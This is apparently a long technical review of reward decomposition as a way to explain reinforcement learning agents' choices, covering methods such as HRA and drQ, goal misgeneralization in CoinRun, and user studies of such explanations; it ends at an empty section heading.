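HRA counts both prizes although the agent can only have one. The same thing happens whenever the components favour different actions, so HRA generally overestimates. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) designed HRA to speed up learning and used it to achieve above-human performance on Ms. Pacman. They acknowledged that choosing by HRA's totals does not generally give the best policy, but accepted this because very different value functions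 can lead to the same choices, and some are much easier to learn. But good choices based on wrong predictions are a problem for someone who wants an explanation.

The second algorithm goes back to *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Russell and Zimdars. They gave each reward function its own subagent, and a central arbitrator picked the action with the largest sum of Q-values. The overall policy is optimal if the subagents learn with Sarsa, which updates on the action actually taken, but not if each subagent updates as if the action with its own highest Q-value will come next.

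The drawback of drSARSA for explanation is that its components include the consequences of the random actions that an agent takes, with some probability ε, to explore while it learns. An agent learning to walk along a cliff will occasionally step off it, so its cliff component will be too negative for the trained agent, which usually has exploration turned off. Reducing ε doesn't solve this, because an explanation compares the chosen action with alternatives that the agent normally avoids, and the agent can only learn their values by trying them.

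An *off-policy* algorithm learns about one policy while following another. HRA and drQ are both off-policy, but each of HRA's components refers to the policy that would be best for that component alone. Only drQ both learns off-policy and gives components that all refer to the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the largest total.

Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from earlier work on teams of agents and gave the first proof that its components converge to the right values. If π* is the optimal policy for the total reward, then with probability 1, for every component, state and action,

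Q_c(s, a) → Q_c^π*(s, a)

The proof assumes that the agent stores its values in a table, with an entry for every combination of state, action and reward component, and that it updates every state-action pair infinitely often. The learning rates for each pair must sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum, as with a rate of 1/n at the nth update. Such rates are large enough in total to correct any early mistake, but shrink fast enough for random variation to average out.

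The totals are the easier part of the proof. All of drQ's components use the same next action, the one with the largest total, so adding up their updates gives the ordinary Q-learning update, which researchers already knew to converge. The components are harder because the action they assume can change whenever the totals change. Early in learning, an update therefore need not bring them closer to the right values. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that after a finite number of updates the process does start to close in on them. (If two actions tie for best, there is more than one optimal policy, and the components may depend on which one the agent follows.)

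Most practical agents use neural networks instead of tables. Juozapaitis and colleagues built network versions of all three algorithms, but the theorem doesn't cover those versions. The theorem also doesn't cover states that never come up in training, because the agent can't update those infinitely often.

### From components to reasons

To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the components of one from those of the other. The result is a *reward difference explanation* (RDX):

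Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. A bar chart can show the RDX with one bar for each type of reward.

For example, a delivery robot can cross a park or follow the road. Its reward has four components: a positive reward for the delivery and penalties for delay, battery use and collisions.

| | Delivery | Delay | Battery | Collisions | Total |
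|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the park | 18 | −4 | −3 | −7 | 4 |
| Follow the road | 14 | −9 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Difference | +4 | +5 | −1 | −6 | +2 |

The robot crosses the park because that option's total is 2 points higher. The RDX is the bottom row without the total. It shows that, by the robot's estimates, crossing the park means delivering sooner and losing less to delay, but using more battery power and running a higher risk of collisions.

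With a dozen components, such a chart would be hard to take in. The *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX) picks out the reasons that matter most. It starts from the total disadvantage of a₁, the sum of all the negative differences without their signs:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over all c with Δ_c < 0

The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum is greater than d. The robot's disadvantage, d, is 1 + 6 = 7. Neither delay (5) nor delivery (4) exceeds 7 alone, but together they come to 9, so MSX⁺ contains both. A computer can find MSX⁺ by adding positive reasons from the largest down until the sum exceeds d.

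The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why all the reasons in MSX⁺ are necessary. Leaving out the smallest of them gives an advantage that is just insufficient:

v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, over all c in MSX⁺

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative reasons whose combined size is greater than v. For the robot, v = 9 − 4 = 5, and the collision risk of 6 alone exceeds that. The full explanation is that the robot crossed the park because of the delivery and the delay, despite the collision risk. It leaves out battery use. If two sets are equally small, the method uses the one with the larger sum.

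The explanation depends on how the designer divided the reward. If the designer had merged delivery and delay into one "speed" component, its difference would be +9 and it would be a sufficient reason by itself, though the robot's behaviour and totals would be the same. Van Seijen and colleagues note that any reward function has infinitely many decompositions, so the useful ones are those whose parts mean something to the person reading the chart.

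### An agent that waits for gold it never collects

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid small enough that they could calculate the true value of every component. Gold bars are worth 10 points and do not end the episode. A cliff deducts 10 points, and the episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, a monster or either of two treasures. The best route leads around and along the cliffs to the larger treasure, which is worth 15 points.

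The components that drQ and drSARSA learned ended up almost equal to the correct values for each agent's current policy. Both agents found the best route, so drSARSA's theoretical weakness made little difference here. HRA's components remained far from the correct values, and its agent never learned that route.

In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent should go up. Instead it goes right, hits a wall, and stays in the cell until the episode runs out. The agent's treasure component is similar for all four actions, but its gold component is higher for the three that don't end the episode. The gold component is calculated as if the agent will go to the gold next, and the treasure component as if it will take the treasure. Going right therefore seems to leave both available, while going up gives only the treasure. One step later the agent is in the same cell with the same component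 values, so it goes right again.

HRA's components predict gold that its own policy never collects. They still explain the choice, because the agent picks the action with the largest total, and the gold prediction makes the total for "right" the largest. "It went right because it predicted more gold" is a faithful explanation, although the prediction is false. Someone looking at the bar chart could easily conclude that the agent was heading for the gold. The chart is a reliable guide to what the agent will do next only if its components are accurate predictions as well as the cause of the choice.

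### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

In the game Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft by choosing when to fire its main engine or one of two side engines. A safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and using fuel subtracts a small amount. An untrained agent would rarely land safely, so the game also gives *shaping rewards*, extra points that guide learning. The agent earns them for staying upright, touching the ground with its legs, getting closer to the landing pad and avoiding high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the whole reward into eight components.

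The drQ agent learned to land safely and consistently. The researchers then looked at one moment near the pad and compared the agent's choice to fire the main engine with doing nothing. They thought this choice should depend mainly on preventing a crash. But the MSX consisted mostly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any influence. They found much the same at other decision points and with the drSARSA agent.

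Reward decomposition succeeded here in showing that the agent's decisions depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards, which the designers add only to help the lander land safely. The agent's good landings did not reveal this, and a single Q-value would not have either. The problem lies in the specified reward, which gave the shaping terms a priority that the designers had not intended. The decomposition could expose this because the shaping terms were among its components, whereas a proxy that the designers had never thought of would not be.

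Shaping rewards don't have to affect an agent's choices. If the shaping reward at each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score for how promising a state is and equals zero at the end of the episode, the intermediate terms cancel. The discounted total from state s is then −Φ(s), whatever the agent does. Van Seijen and colleagues mention the known result that such *potential-based* rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their bars in an RDX would have no length, because their Q-value would be the same for every action. The long bars in Lunar Lander therefore mean that the shaping rewards there favoured some actions over others, unless the network's estimates were wrong.

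Some estimates in these experiments were wrong. For the HRA agent, some penalties had huge positive Q-values, which is impossible because penalties can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam could push these estimates slightly above zero, and the error grew because later updates build on earlier estimates. Nobody would have noticed the error in a total that mixes rewards and penalties, because such a total can have either sign.

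### Agents with a separate actor

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to actor-critic agents. The critic has one output for each component, each output learns from its own part of the reward, and the sum of the outputs is used to improve the actor. The researchers tried this on soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions such as setting an engine's thrust.

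Learning many predictions is harder than learning one, and the simplest decomposed version performed significantly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic across eight benchmark tasks. MacGlashan and colleagues fixed this with two changes. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. The first change is to take all the components from whichever critic has the lower total, instead of taking the lower estimate for each component. The second is a training method that handles conflicts between components. The resulting agent did slightly better overall than ordinary soft actor-critic.

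An RDX compares two actions, which is awkward when the agent can choose from a continuous range. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure the *influence* of component i:

I_i(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, λ is a step size, and ∇_a is the gradient, the direction and steepness of change as the action varies around the one the actor picks. The total is a sum, so the difference between the two gradients is the gradient of component i multiplied by its weight in the reward. If the agent will receive the same value from a component whatever it does, that component can therefore add a large amount to the total without influencing the choice of action.

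In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, and MacGlashan and colleagues also suspected that the agent relied on them too much. This supports the earlier finding well because it comes from a different algorithm and measure.

They also used influence to improve a two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had the most influence, and the critic predicted almost no forward progress. This suggested that the penalty was discouraging the robot from trying to walk. When they started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robot made progress sooner. In one episode after training, the forward reward had the most influence except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it could no longer move forward.

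The components describe only the critic, but soft actor-critic links the actor to the critic by training it to pick actions that the critic rates highly. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that this link is weaker in algorithms that train the actor on the rewards it actually receives. In those agents, a component may poorly explain the actor's choices. In CoinRun, for example, the critic assigned value to the wall, but the actor ran through it.

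### When the reward arrives

Two actions can also differ in when their rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the Q-value by time instead of by type. The network predicts the reward for each of the next N steps separately, plus one number for all rewards after that. These predictions also add up to the Q-value.

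In their example, a drone can go down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or up to a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The predictions by time step explain the difference:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

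Both routes lead to 4 points, and the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games to make such predictions. The agents came close to their original scores, and training ran about 10% slower. In the submarine game Seaquest, the predictions for firing and for waiting each had a spike, slightly later for waiting, and were the same after that. Firing would thus bring a reward sooner but make no lasting difference. This kind of explanation doesn't need a reward with named parts, but it doesn't identify what the reward is for. Towers and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of decomposition in future work.

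### Robots and the wider use of the method

Explaining a robot's individual movements is not very useful, because an arm that moves left might be reaching for any of several objects on that side. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by treating "pick up the object at this point" as a single action. Their simulated arm had to pick up cubes rather than bowls, in a preferred order of colour. It learned one map of Q-values for colour and one for shape, using the same kind of update as drQ, and chose the point where their sum was highest. About 91% of its choices were correct, compared with 88% for an agent that learned from the total reward.

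In one scene the arm preferred a blue cube to a red one. The colour value was 0.54 higher for the blue cube, and the shape value was 0.229 higher for the red cube. ChatGPT turned numbers like these into sentences and answered questions about them. Both objects were cubes, so the difference in shape value was probably an error in the network's estimates, but ChatGPT's answer presented it as a real advantage of the red cube.

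Reward decomposition also doesn't show which parts of the state the network's estimate of each component depends on, as Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Their extension learns a set of features for each component. These features should contain enough information to predict that component and as little else as possible.

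Reward decomposition has become the standard way to explain an agent's choice by its expected rewards, but it is a small part of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Ten explained actions by expected reward, and eight of those used reward decomposition. Most of the eight combined it with another kind of explanation, such as maps of the pixels that affected the agent's choice or a picture of what would have happened after a different action.

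The method has since reached other areas of engineering. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents drQ and its two types of explanation to radio systems researchers. Some engineers decompose rewards purely to train better agents, as van Seijen and colleagues did. For example, *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a robot learner with a separate value function for each part of its reward.

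Designers don't always write a reward as separate parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that asks a language model to rewrite the code of a controller's reward function so that it returns each component separately, with a short name. An engineer can check that the new components add up to the old reward, but this doesn't show whether the names describe the components well.

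## What reward-based explanations show when the learned goal is a proxy

Supporters of reward decomposition have made strong claims for it. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) contrast it with maps of the pixels that influence an agent, which researchers compute after training and which may therefore not be faithful to the network. The agent learns its component values during training, so Septon and colleagues argue that these values "reflect its true decision-making policy" and its intentions. Saulières likewise writes that looking at the type of reward the agent seeks to maximise is enough to understand a choice. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) even equates an agent's goal with maximising its cumulative reward.

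The claim about decision-making is correct in one respect, since an agent that takes the action with the largest total acts on its component values. The claim about intentions goes further, because the agent computes only the numbers and the designer names the components. Septon and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed a mismatch between the names and the numbers. Their agents played the same games they had trained on. In Pacman, the researchers also determined what each agent preferred partly from its Q-values, which are the numbers the explanation displays. The agents also learned with HRA, whose components don't describe the policy the agent follows.

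Whether a chart of components is misleading depends on what went wrong in training. If the agent balances the designer's components in a way the designer didn't want, the chart shows it, as it did with the shaping rewards in Lunar Lander. If a designer gave a separate bonus for every step to the right and the agent went right for the bonus, the "bonus" bar would be long. The chart doesn't show how to fix the balance, because, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, the components describe only the current policy, not the one the agent would learn under new weights. But the chart hides a proxy that the designer never thought of, because the proxy has no bar and its value appears under the name of whatever reward it led to in training.

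### The corridor agent's "coin" value

The corridor with a coin is small enough to work this out exactly. The coin is again worth 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and the discount is 0.9. The coin is in cell 5 in training. In the test, it is in cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3.

Suppose the agent uses drQ to learn one Q-value component for the coin and one for step costs, and always takes the action with the larger total. Its network receives the agent's cell and the coin's cell as input. The coin's cell never changed in training, so the network could predict every reward without using it. Suppose the network ignores that input.

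In training, the agent in cell 3 can reach the coin by taking two steps to the right. The coin reward arrives on the second step, so it is discounted once to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the step penalties total 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the agent first steps left to cell 2, it needs three more steps to reach the coin. The coin reward is then discounted to 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and the step penalties total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439. These values are all correct in training. The network produces the same values in the test because it ignores the only input that has changed.

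| In cell 3, with the coin in cell 1 | Coin | Step cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that ignores the coin's position, going right | 9 | −1.9 | 7.1 |
| Agent that ignores the coin's position, going left | 7.29 | −3.439 | 3.851 |
| Right minus left | +1.71 | +1.539 | +3.249 |
| Correct coin-seeker, going right | 7.29 | −3.439 | 3.851 |
| Correct coin-seeker, going left | 9 | −1.9 | 7.1 |
| Right minus left | −1.71 | −1.539 | −3.249 |

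The coin is on the left, but the agent goes right and will never collect it. Anyone reading the third row would conclude that the agent goes right to get the coin sooner and save steps. The values of an agent that correctly seeks the coin are the mirror image of these.

The shorter form of the explanation gives no warning either. Both differences favour going right, and Juozapaitis and colleagues write that in such cases the minimal sufficient explanation is empty, which indicates that the agent believes one action to be better in all respects. (Read strictly, their formula would return the coin as the only reason, because the sum of the reasons has to exceed a disadvantage of zero.)

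Suppose the episode has no time limit and the agent keeps pushing against the end wall once it reaches cell 5. It collects no coin and loses 1 point per step forever, a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Stepping left first doesn't change this total, because the agent turns round in cell 2 and ends up at the same wall. Accurate components would therefore be 0 for the coin and −10 for step costs in either direction. Both differences would be zero, so the two reasons in the chart are left over from training.

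The proof that drQ's components converge to the right values doesn't apply here, because the state "agent in cell 3, coin in cell 1" never occurs in training. If a designer defined the state as the agent's cell alone, every state in which the agent has to act would occur in training, but the proof would guarantee the right values only for the training corridor, and the test corridor gives different rewards. Either way, the guarantee covers only situations in which the coin is at the right end, where the two objectives lead to the same actions.

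The label on the bar is also arbitrary, and the training record can't correct it. If the designer had written the reward as "10 points for entering cell 5", every reward in training would have been the same, and so would the trained network. The bar would then be labeled "right end", and the explanation would be correct in the test. Asking a language model to name the components, as in *TalkToAgent*, doesn't solve this, because the model takes the names from the reward function's code.

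The original label could still be right if the agent is pursuing the coin but is wrong about where it is. For a single choice, this reading fits the corridor agent as well as any other. In CliffWorld, the HRA agent went right because it predicted more gold, and that explanation was faithful even though the prediction was false. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that value estimates are an agent's beliefs, not ground truth.

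The reward-based explanation is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do next. The coin's position is one of the agent's inputs, but its "belief" about the coin stays the same wherever the coin is. Someone who expected the agent to seek the coin would be wrong whenever the coin was on the left. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the CoinRun study, counts a system as having an objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict its behaviour. By that standard, "reach the right end" describes the corridor agent better.

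### What the CoinRun critic valued

In the corridor example, the agent ignores the coin by assumption. Experiments on CoinRun tested whether a real network had learned something similar. The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so a reward decomposition would have a single component, equal to the critic's entire output. An experiment on the critic is therefore close to an experiment on a "coin" bar, although the critic rates whole situations rather than individual actions.

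*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explained a CoinRun critic in terms of the coin before anyone had moved the coin. It described the critic's output as a time-discounted estimate of the probability that the agent would complete the level, and divided this estimate among the objects the network detected on the screen. A positive share was "good news", meaning that the object raised the agent's estimated chance of collecting the coin. Coins usually had positive shares and enemies negative ones.

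Hilton and colleagues tested part of this explanation by editing the network. Removing the feature they had identified as a buzzsaw detector raised the share of levels the agent failed because of a buzzsaw from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead left the network unedited and made buzzsaws invisible, that share was 32.20%, so the network must also have detected buzzsaws in other ways. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures from 0.16% to 4.69%. Both edits concerned hazards, so they do not provide evidence about the role of the coin.

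Hilton and colleagues also saw why the coin's share might be unreliable. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same effect. It could also add nothing for the coin and 2% for the wall. Levels with the coin in its usual place can't show which of these the network does.

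The team behind the CoinRun experiment ran Hilton and colleagues' published network on levels with the coin moved, and it too ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. (These levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.)

Langosco and colleagues then measured what their own critic responded to by comparing its average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A "coin" bar based on this critic would therefore be long at the end of a level even if there were no coin there, and would hardly change when a coin appeared in the middle.

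Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output, by taking the gradient of the output with respect to the image. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, in both training and test levels. They concluded that the wall appeared more important to the critic than the coin, but that the coin might matter somewhat. The maps are weaker evidence than the image comparison. The sign of an effect was often hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value), so they looked only at its size. The image comparison is more direct because it used images with and without the coin, but it compared averages, which could hide a small effect or effects that cancel out.

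A later experiment suggests that such an agent's network may barely respond to the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way, then let it ask an expert for its next move on levels with the coin moved. When uncertainty about its next action triggered these requests, the agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came across the coin. One interpretation they offer is that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin, which would support the idea that the agent wants the coin but is mistaken about where it is.

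Their next experiment counts against that interpretation. They trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One saw the game's images, and the other saw only the features in the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. The helper that saw images called in the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that saw features did so 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one, and tended to call the expert near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't capture whether a coin is present, which would mean that a value computed from those features could not track the coin.

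This evidence is indirect, because a helper may fail to use information that is available. Langosco and colleagues' agent may also have been weakly drawn to the coin. The two teams trained separate agents, which may not have learned exactly the same thing.

### An actor that departs from its critic

The label "end wall" would describe the CoinRun critic more accurately, but it would still be wrong as an explanation of what the agent does, because the critic doesn't choose the actions.

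Langosco and colleagues showed this with the end wall that the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. The agent kept moving right, as it did every time it reached the wall. An actor that followed the critic's values would have stopped there or turned back after going through. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, but the actor had learned to move right, an objective that Langosco and colleagues call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

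The actor's behavior can differ from what the critic values on new levels because training only requires the two to match on the training levels. On those levels, moving right was a good way to reach the wall, and no level continued beyond it, so the actor never had to learn to stop. The mismatch arose even though the actor and critic shared most of their network, including all the layers that process the image, and had separate parts only after those shared layers.

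Actors and critics with fully separate networks seem to differ even more. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared separate and shared networks on the family of games that includes CoinRun in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. With separate networks, the critic's features held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The actor's features from consecutive moments held 23% more information about which action the agent had taken, and the critic's held 48% less.

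Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, the actor only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The critic has to predict future reward, which also depends on facts such as how many parts are left. An explanation based on the critic could therefore mention facts that play no role in the actor's choice. Garcin and colleagues didn't study agents with a wrong goal, but their work makes it less surprising that Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic learned different proxies.

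The error can't occur in an agent without a separate actor. If the agent always takes the action with the largest total, and the chart shows the values that make up those totals, the chart can't show one preference while the agent acts on another. The corridor agent works this way. The label "coin" on its chart hides the proxy, but the chart's numbers correctly explain every step. Soft actor-critic is an intermediate case because it trains the actor to follow the critic, but only in situations the agent has experienced.

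Langosco and colleagues note that when an agent has a separate actor and critic, a difference between the two could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. A chart based on that critic would correctly show that turning back for the coin was the better choice, while the actor kept running right. The mismatch would at least be visible, because the agent would be taking an action with a lower value on the chart.

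### Checking the "coin" bar

The best defence of reward decomposition is that its errors are easy to check. Each component value is a prediction about a particular reward, so an engineer can compare it with the reward the agent receives. In the test corridor, the agent predicts 9 points of discounted coin reward and receives none. An undecomposed Q-value would also be wrong, but it wouldn't show which reward was missing.

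MacGlashan and colleagues used this check on a Lunar Lander agent that had learned to land. Most of its components matched the rewards it received, but the landing component stayed flat at the end of an episode when it should have changed. They found that the simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown and that the agent's inputs don't change in the meantime, so the agent couldn't tell how close the reward was. When they added an input for the time since the lander stopped moving, the predictions improved markedly.

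The comparison can also be made one step at a time, without waiting for the whole episode. For the coin component, the error at each step is

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the coin reward for that step. When the corridor agent moves from cell 3 to cell 4, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so nothing appears to be wrong. The error shows up only when the agent enters cell 5 and finds no coin. Its size depends on how the network values cell 5, where every training episode had ended. If that value is 0, the error is −10. If it is 10, as though the coin were one more step away, the error is only −1, but it recurs every time the agent pushes against the wall.

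Such a check therefore detects the proxy only after the agent has acted on it. Trinh and colleagues' agent had a similar problem. It mostly asked for help after passing the coin, and asking at random moments worked significantly better.

A failed prediction also doesn't identify the agent's objective. An agent that was seeking the coin, but misjudged a jump and fell into a pit, would have predicted a coin and received none. The lander in MacGlashan and colleagues' study also mispredicted its reward, but it did so because it lacked a suitable input, and it showed no sign of having learned a wrong goal. All these comparisons also need a situation in which the coin and the proxy are separated, because the corridor agent's predictions are perfect on the training levels.

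Moving the coin and watching the bar is quicker, because the agent doesn't have to act. With the agent in cell 3, an engineer moves the coin from cell 5 to cell 1. A coin-seeker's coin value for going right falls from 9 to 7.29, and its coin value for going left rises from 7.29 to 9. The values of the agent that ignores the coin stay the same. Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared images with and without a coin. If an agent has a separate actor, the engineer also has to watch its action probabilities, since the critic may respond to the coin when the actor doesn't.

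The test is easy to run, but someone first has to suspect that the coin's position matters. Maps of which pixels affect each component might suggest what to test. Lu and colleagues found that such maps for a component's immediate reward were more informative about the agent's current behaviour than those for its Q-value, which combines everything the agent expects later. But if an agent has only ever seen coins beside the end wall, its prediction of the immediate reward could depend on the wall too. Hilton and colleagues found a hint of this when they searched for moments when their critic's expectations were wrong. In one case, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape, which happened to be next to a wall, for a coin.

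*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives another test, which doesn't need value estimates. If an agent acts in order to get something, it should change its behaviour when it is going to get that thing anyway. The CoinRun agent behaves the same when the coin is guaranteed, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops travelling to the end of the level when a coin is directly in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. A complete version of the test would have to check combinations of outcomes, which is infeasible in practice. The simple version shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent's behaviour.

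### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have applied reward decomposition to an agent already known to have learned the wrong goal. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) judges explanation methods by how useful they are for repairing agents, and a misgeneralized goal would be a natural fault to include in such a comparison. For now, the claim that a reward component's name can hide a proxy is an inference from how reward decomposition works and from what the CoinRun critic responded to.

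The inference is strong for the critic, since a "coin" component in CoinRun would be the critic's output. It is less certain for agents that choose by decomposed Q-values. The corridor calculation shows what happens if such an agent ignores the coin, but not how often a trained network would do so. With several components, a proxy might also affect more than one bar. In Keys and Chests, for example, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, so any value it placed on surplus keys would have to appear under "chests". If the designer had added a penalty for each step, some of that value might appear as a smaller step penalty instead.

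In a simple experiment, researchers could train a drQ agent in a maze with the cheese always in one corner, confirm that it still goes to that corner when the cheese is elsewhere, and record its "cheese" value as they move the cheese around. If this value was highest for moves toward the cheese while the agent kept going to the corner, another component would have to outweigh it, and the chart would show which one.

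## What people conclude from explanations of an agent's goal

A chart that labels a proxy "coin" does harm only if someone believes the label and then expects the wrong behaviour. Researchers have studied what people conclude from explanations like this by training a few agents, showing participants explanations of the agents' choices, and asking what each agent is trying to do or will do next. Reward-based explanations often improved people's answers, but the researchers usually also used the reward to decide which answers were correct.

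### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simplified strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the target, then saw what the agent did. One group also saw reward bars, which showed the agent's six Q-value components for each action. Another saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the game that most affected each component. A third group saw both, and the control group saw neither.

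At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both reward bars and maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all groups, reward bars improved the descriptions (p = 0.012), while the effect of the maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086).

All eight participants who noticed a fault in the agent had seen the reward bars. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging its allies even when it attacked an enemy, because it had learned with drSARSA and its predictions still included random attacks from exploration. People can therefore use reward bars to catch a wrong prediction, at least when it looks as strange as this one, but a long "coin" bar in CoinRun would look normal.

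The group that saw both explanations was not consistently better at predicting the agent's choices. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation and did not improve during the session. At three decision points, this group did worst and the control group did best. Some people tried to consider everything they had seen, while one control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

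Septon and colleagues instead asked participants to judge, for each pair of rewards, which one an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. Participants saw a sample of moments from the agent's behaviour, either as short videos or as still images with reward bars. After screening, the study had 127 participants for a highway driving game and 159 for Pacman. The highway agents received different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane.

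Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, but in the highway game the groups did not differ in confidence or satisfaction. In Pacman, both ratings were lowest for people who saw videos of randomly chosen moments, but reward bars brought no increase over videos of important moments.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) reports two further highway studies, with 115 and 49 participants, in which many answers were still wrong. People who saw only reward bars identified 45% of the agents' preferences in the first study and 48% in the second. Adding a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action raised these figures to 64% and 63%. In the second study, where everyone saw all the explanations, 53% of participants ranked the combination of bars and video last.

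### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

In their Ms. Pacman study, Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from four options: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. Each question included a game screen and an explanation of the agent's decision there. Every participant answered four questions for each of four explanation methods and rated their confidence in each answer. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

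| Explanation | Accuracy | Confident or very confident answers, out of 400 | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 271 | 56.8% |
| Forecast of the rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 36.7% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 220 | 27.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 23.9% |

The reward forecasts mainly helped people recognize one goal, "lose a life", which they identified 50.5% of the time. They identified the other three goals at rates close to chance. Only the agent trained to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs alone. To tell the other goals apart, they had to work out which pattern of positive rewards matched each goal.

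Participants' success in identifying the "lose a life" reward is weak evidence that they understood what that agent was doing. If the agent had learned only to head for the nearest ghost, its forecasts would be just as negative, and participants would identify its training reward just as easily.

The videos probably worked best because they show behaviour directly. But they came from training, where a proxy and the reward coincide. Training videos of the CoinRun agent would show it running up to the coin and collecting it.

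People were often confident when they were wrong. Of the 48 answers they gave with the highest confidence after reading a description of the next action, only 21% were correct. They also rated these descriptions almost as highly as the videos for helping them understand the goal (3.50 and 3.56 out of 5). The survey had no attention checks after its introduction, and several participants found the explanations confusing, so clearer instructions might have produced better results. Ratings were also a poor guide in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, a 2025 study of 96 people, where satisfaction with an AI agent did not differ significantly among those who received useful explanations, placebo explanations or none.

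### Understanding a strategy without being able to use it

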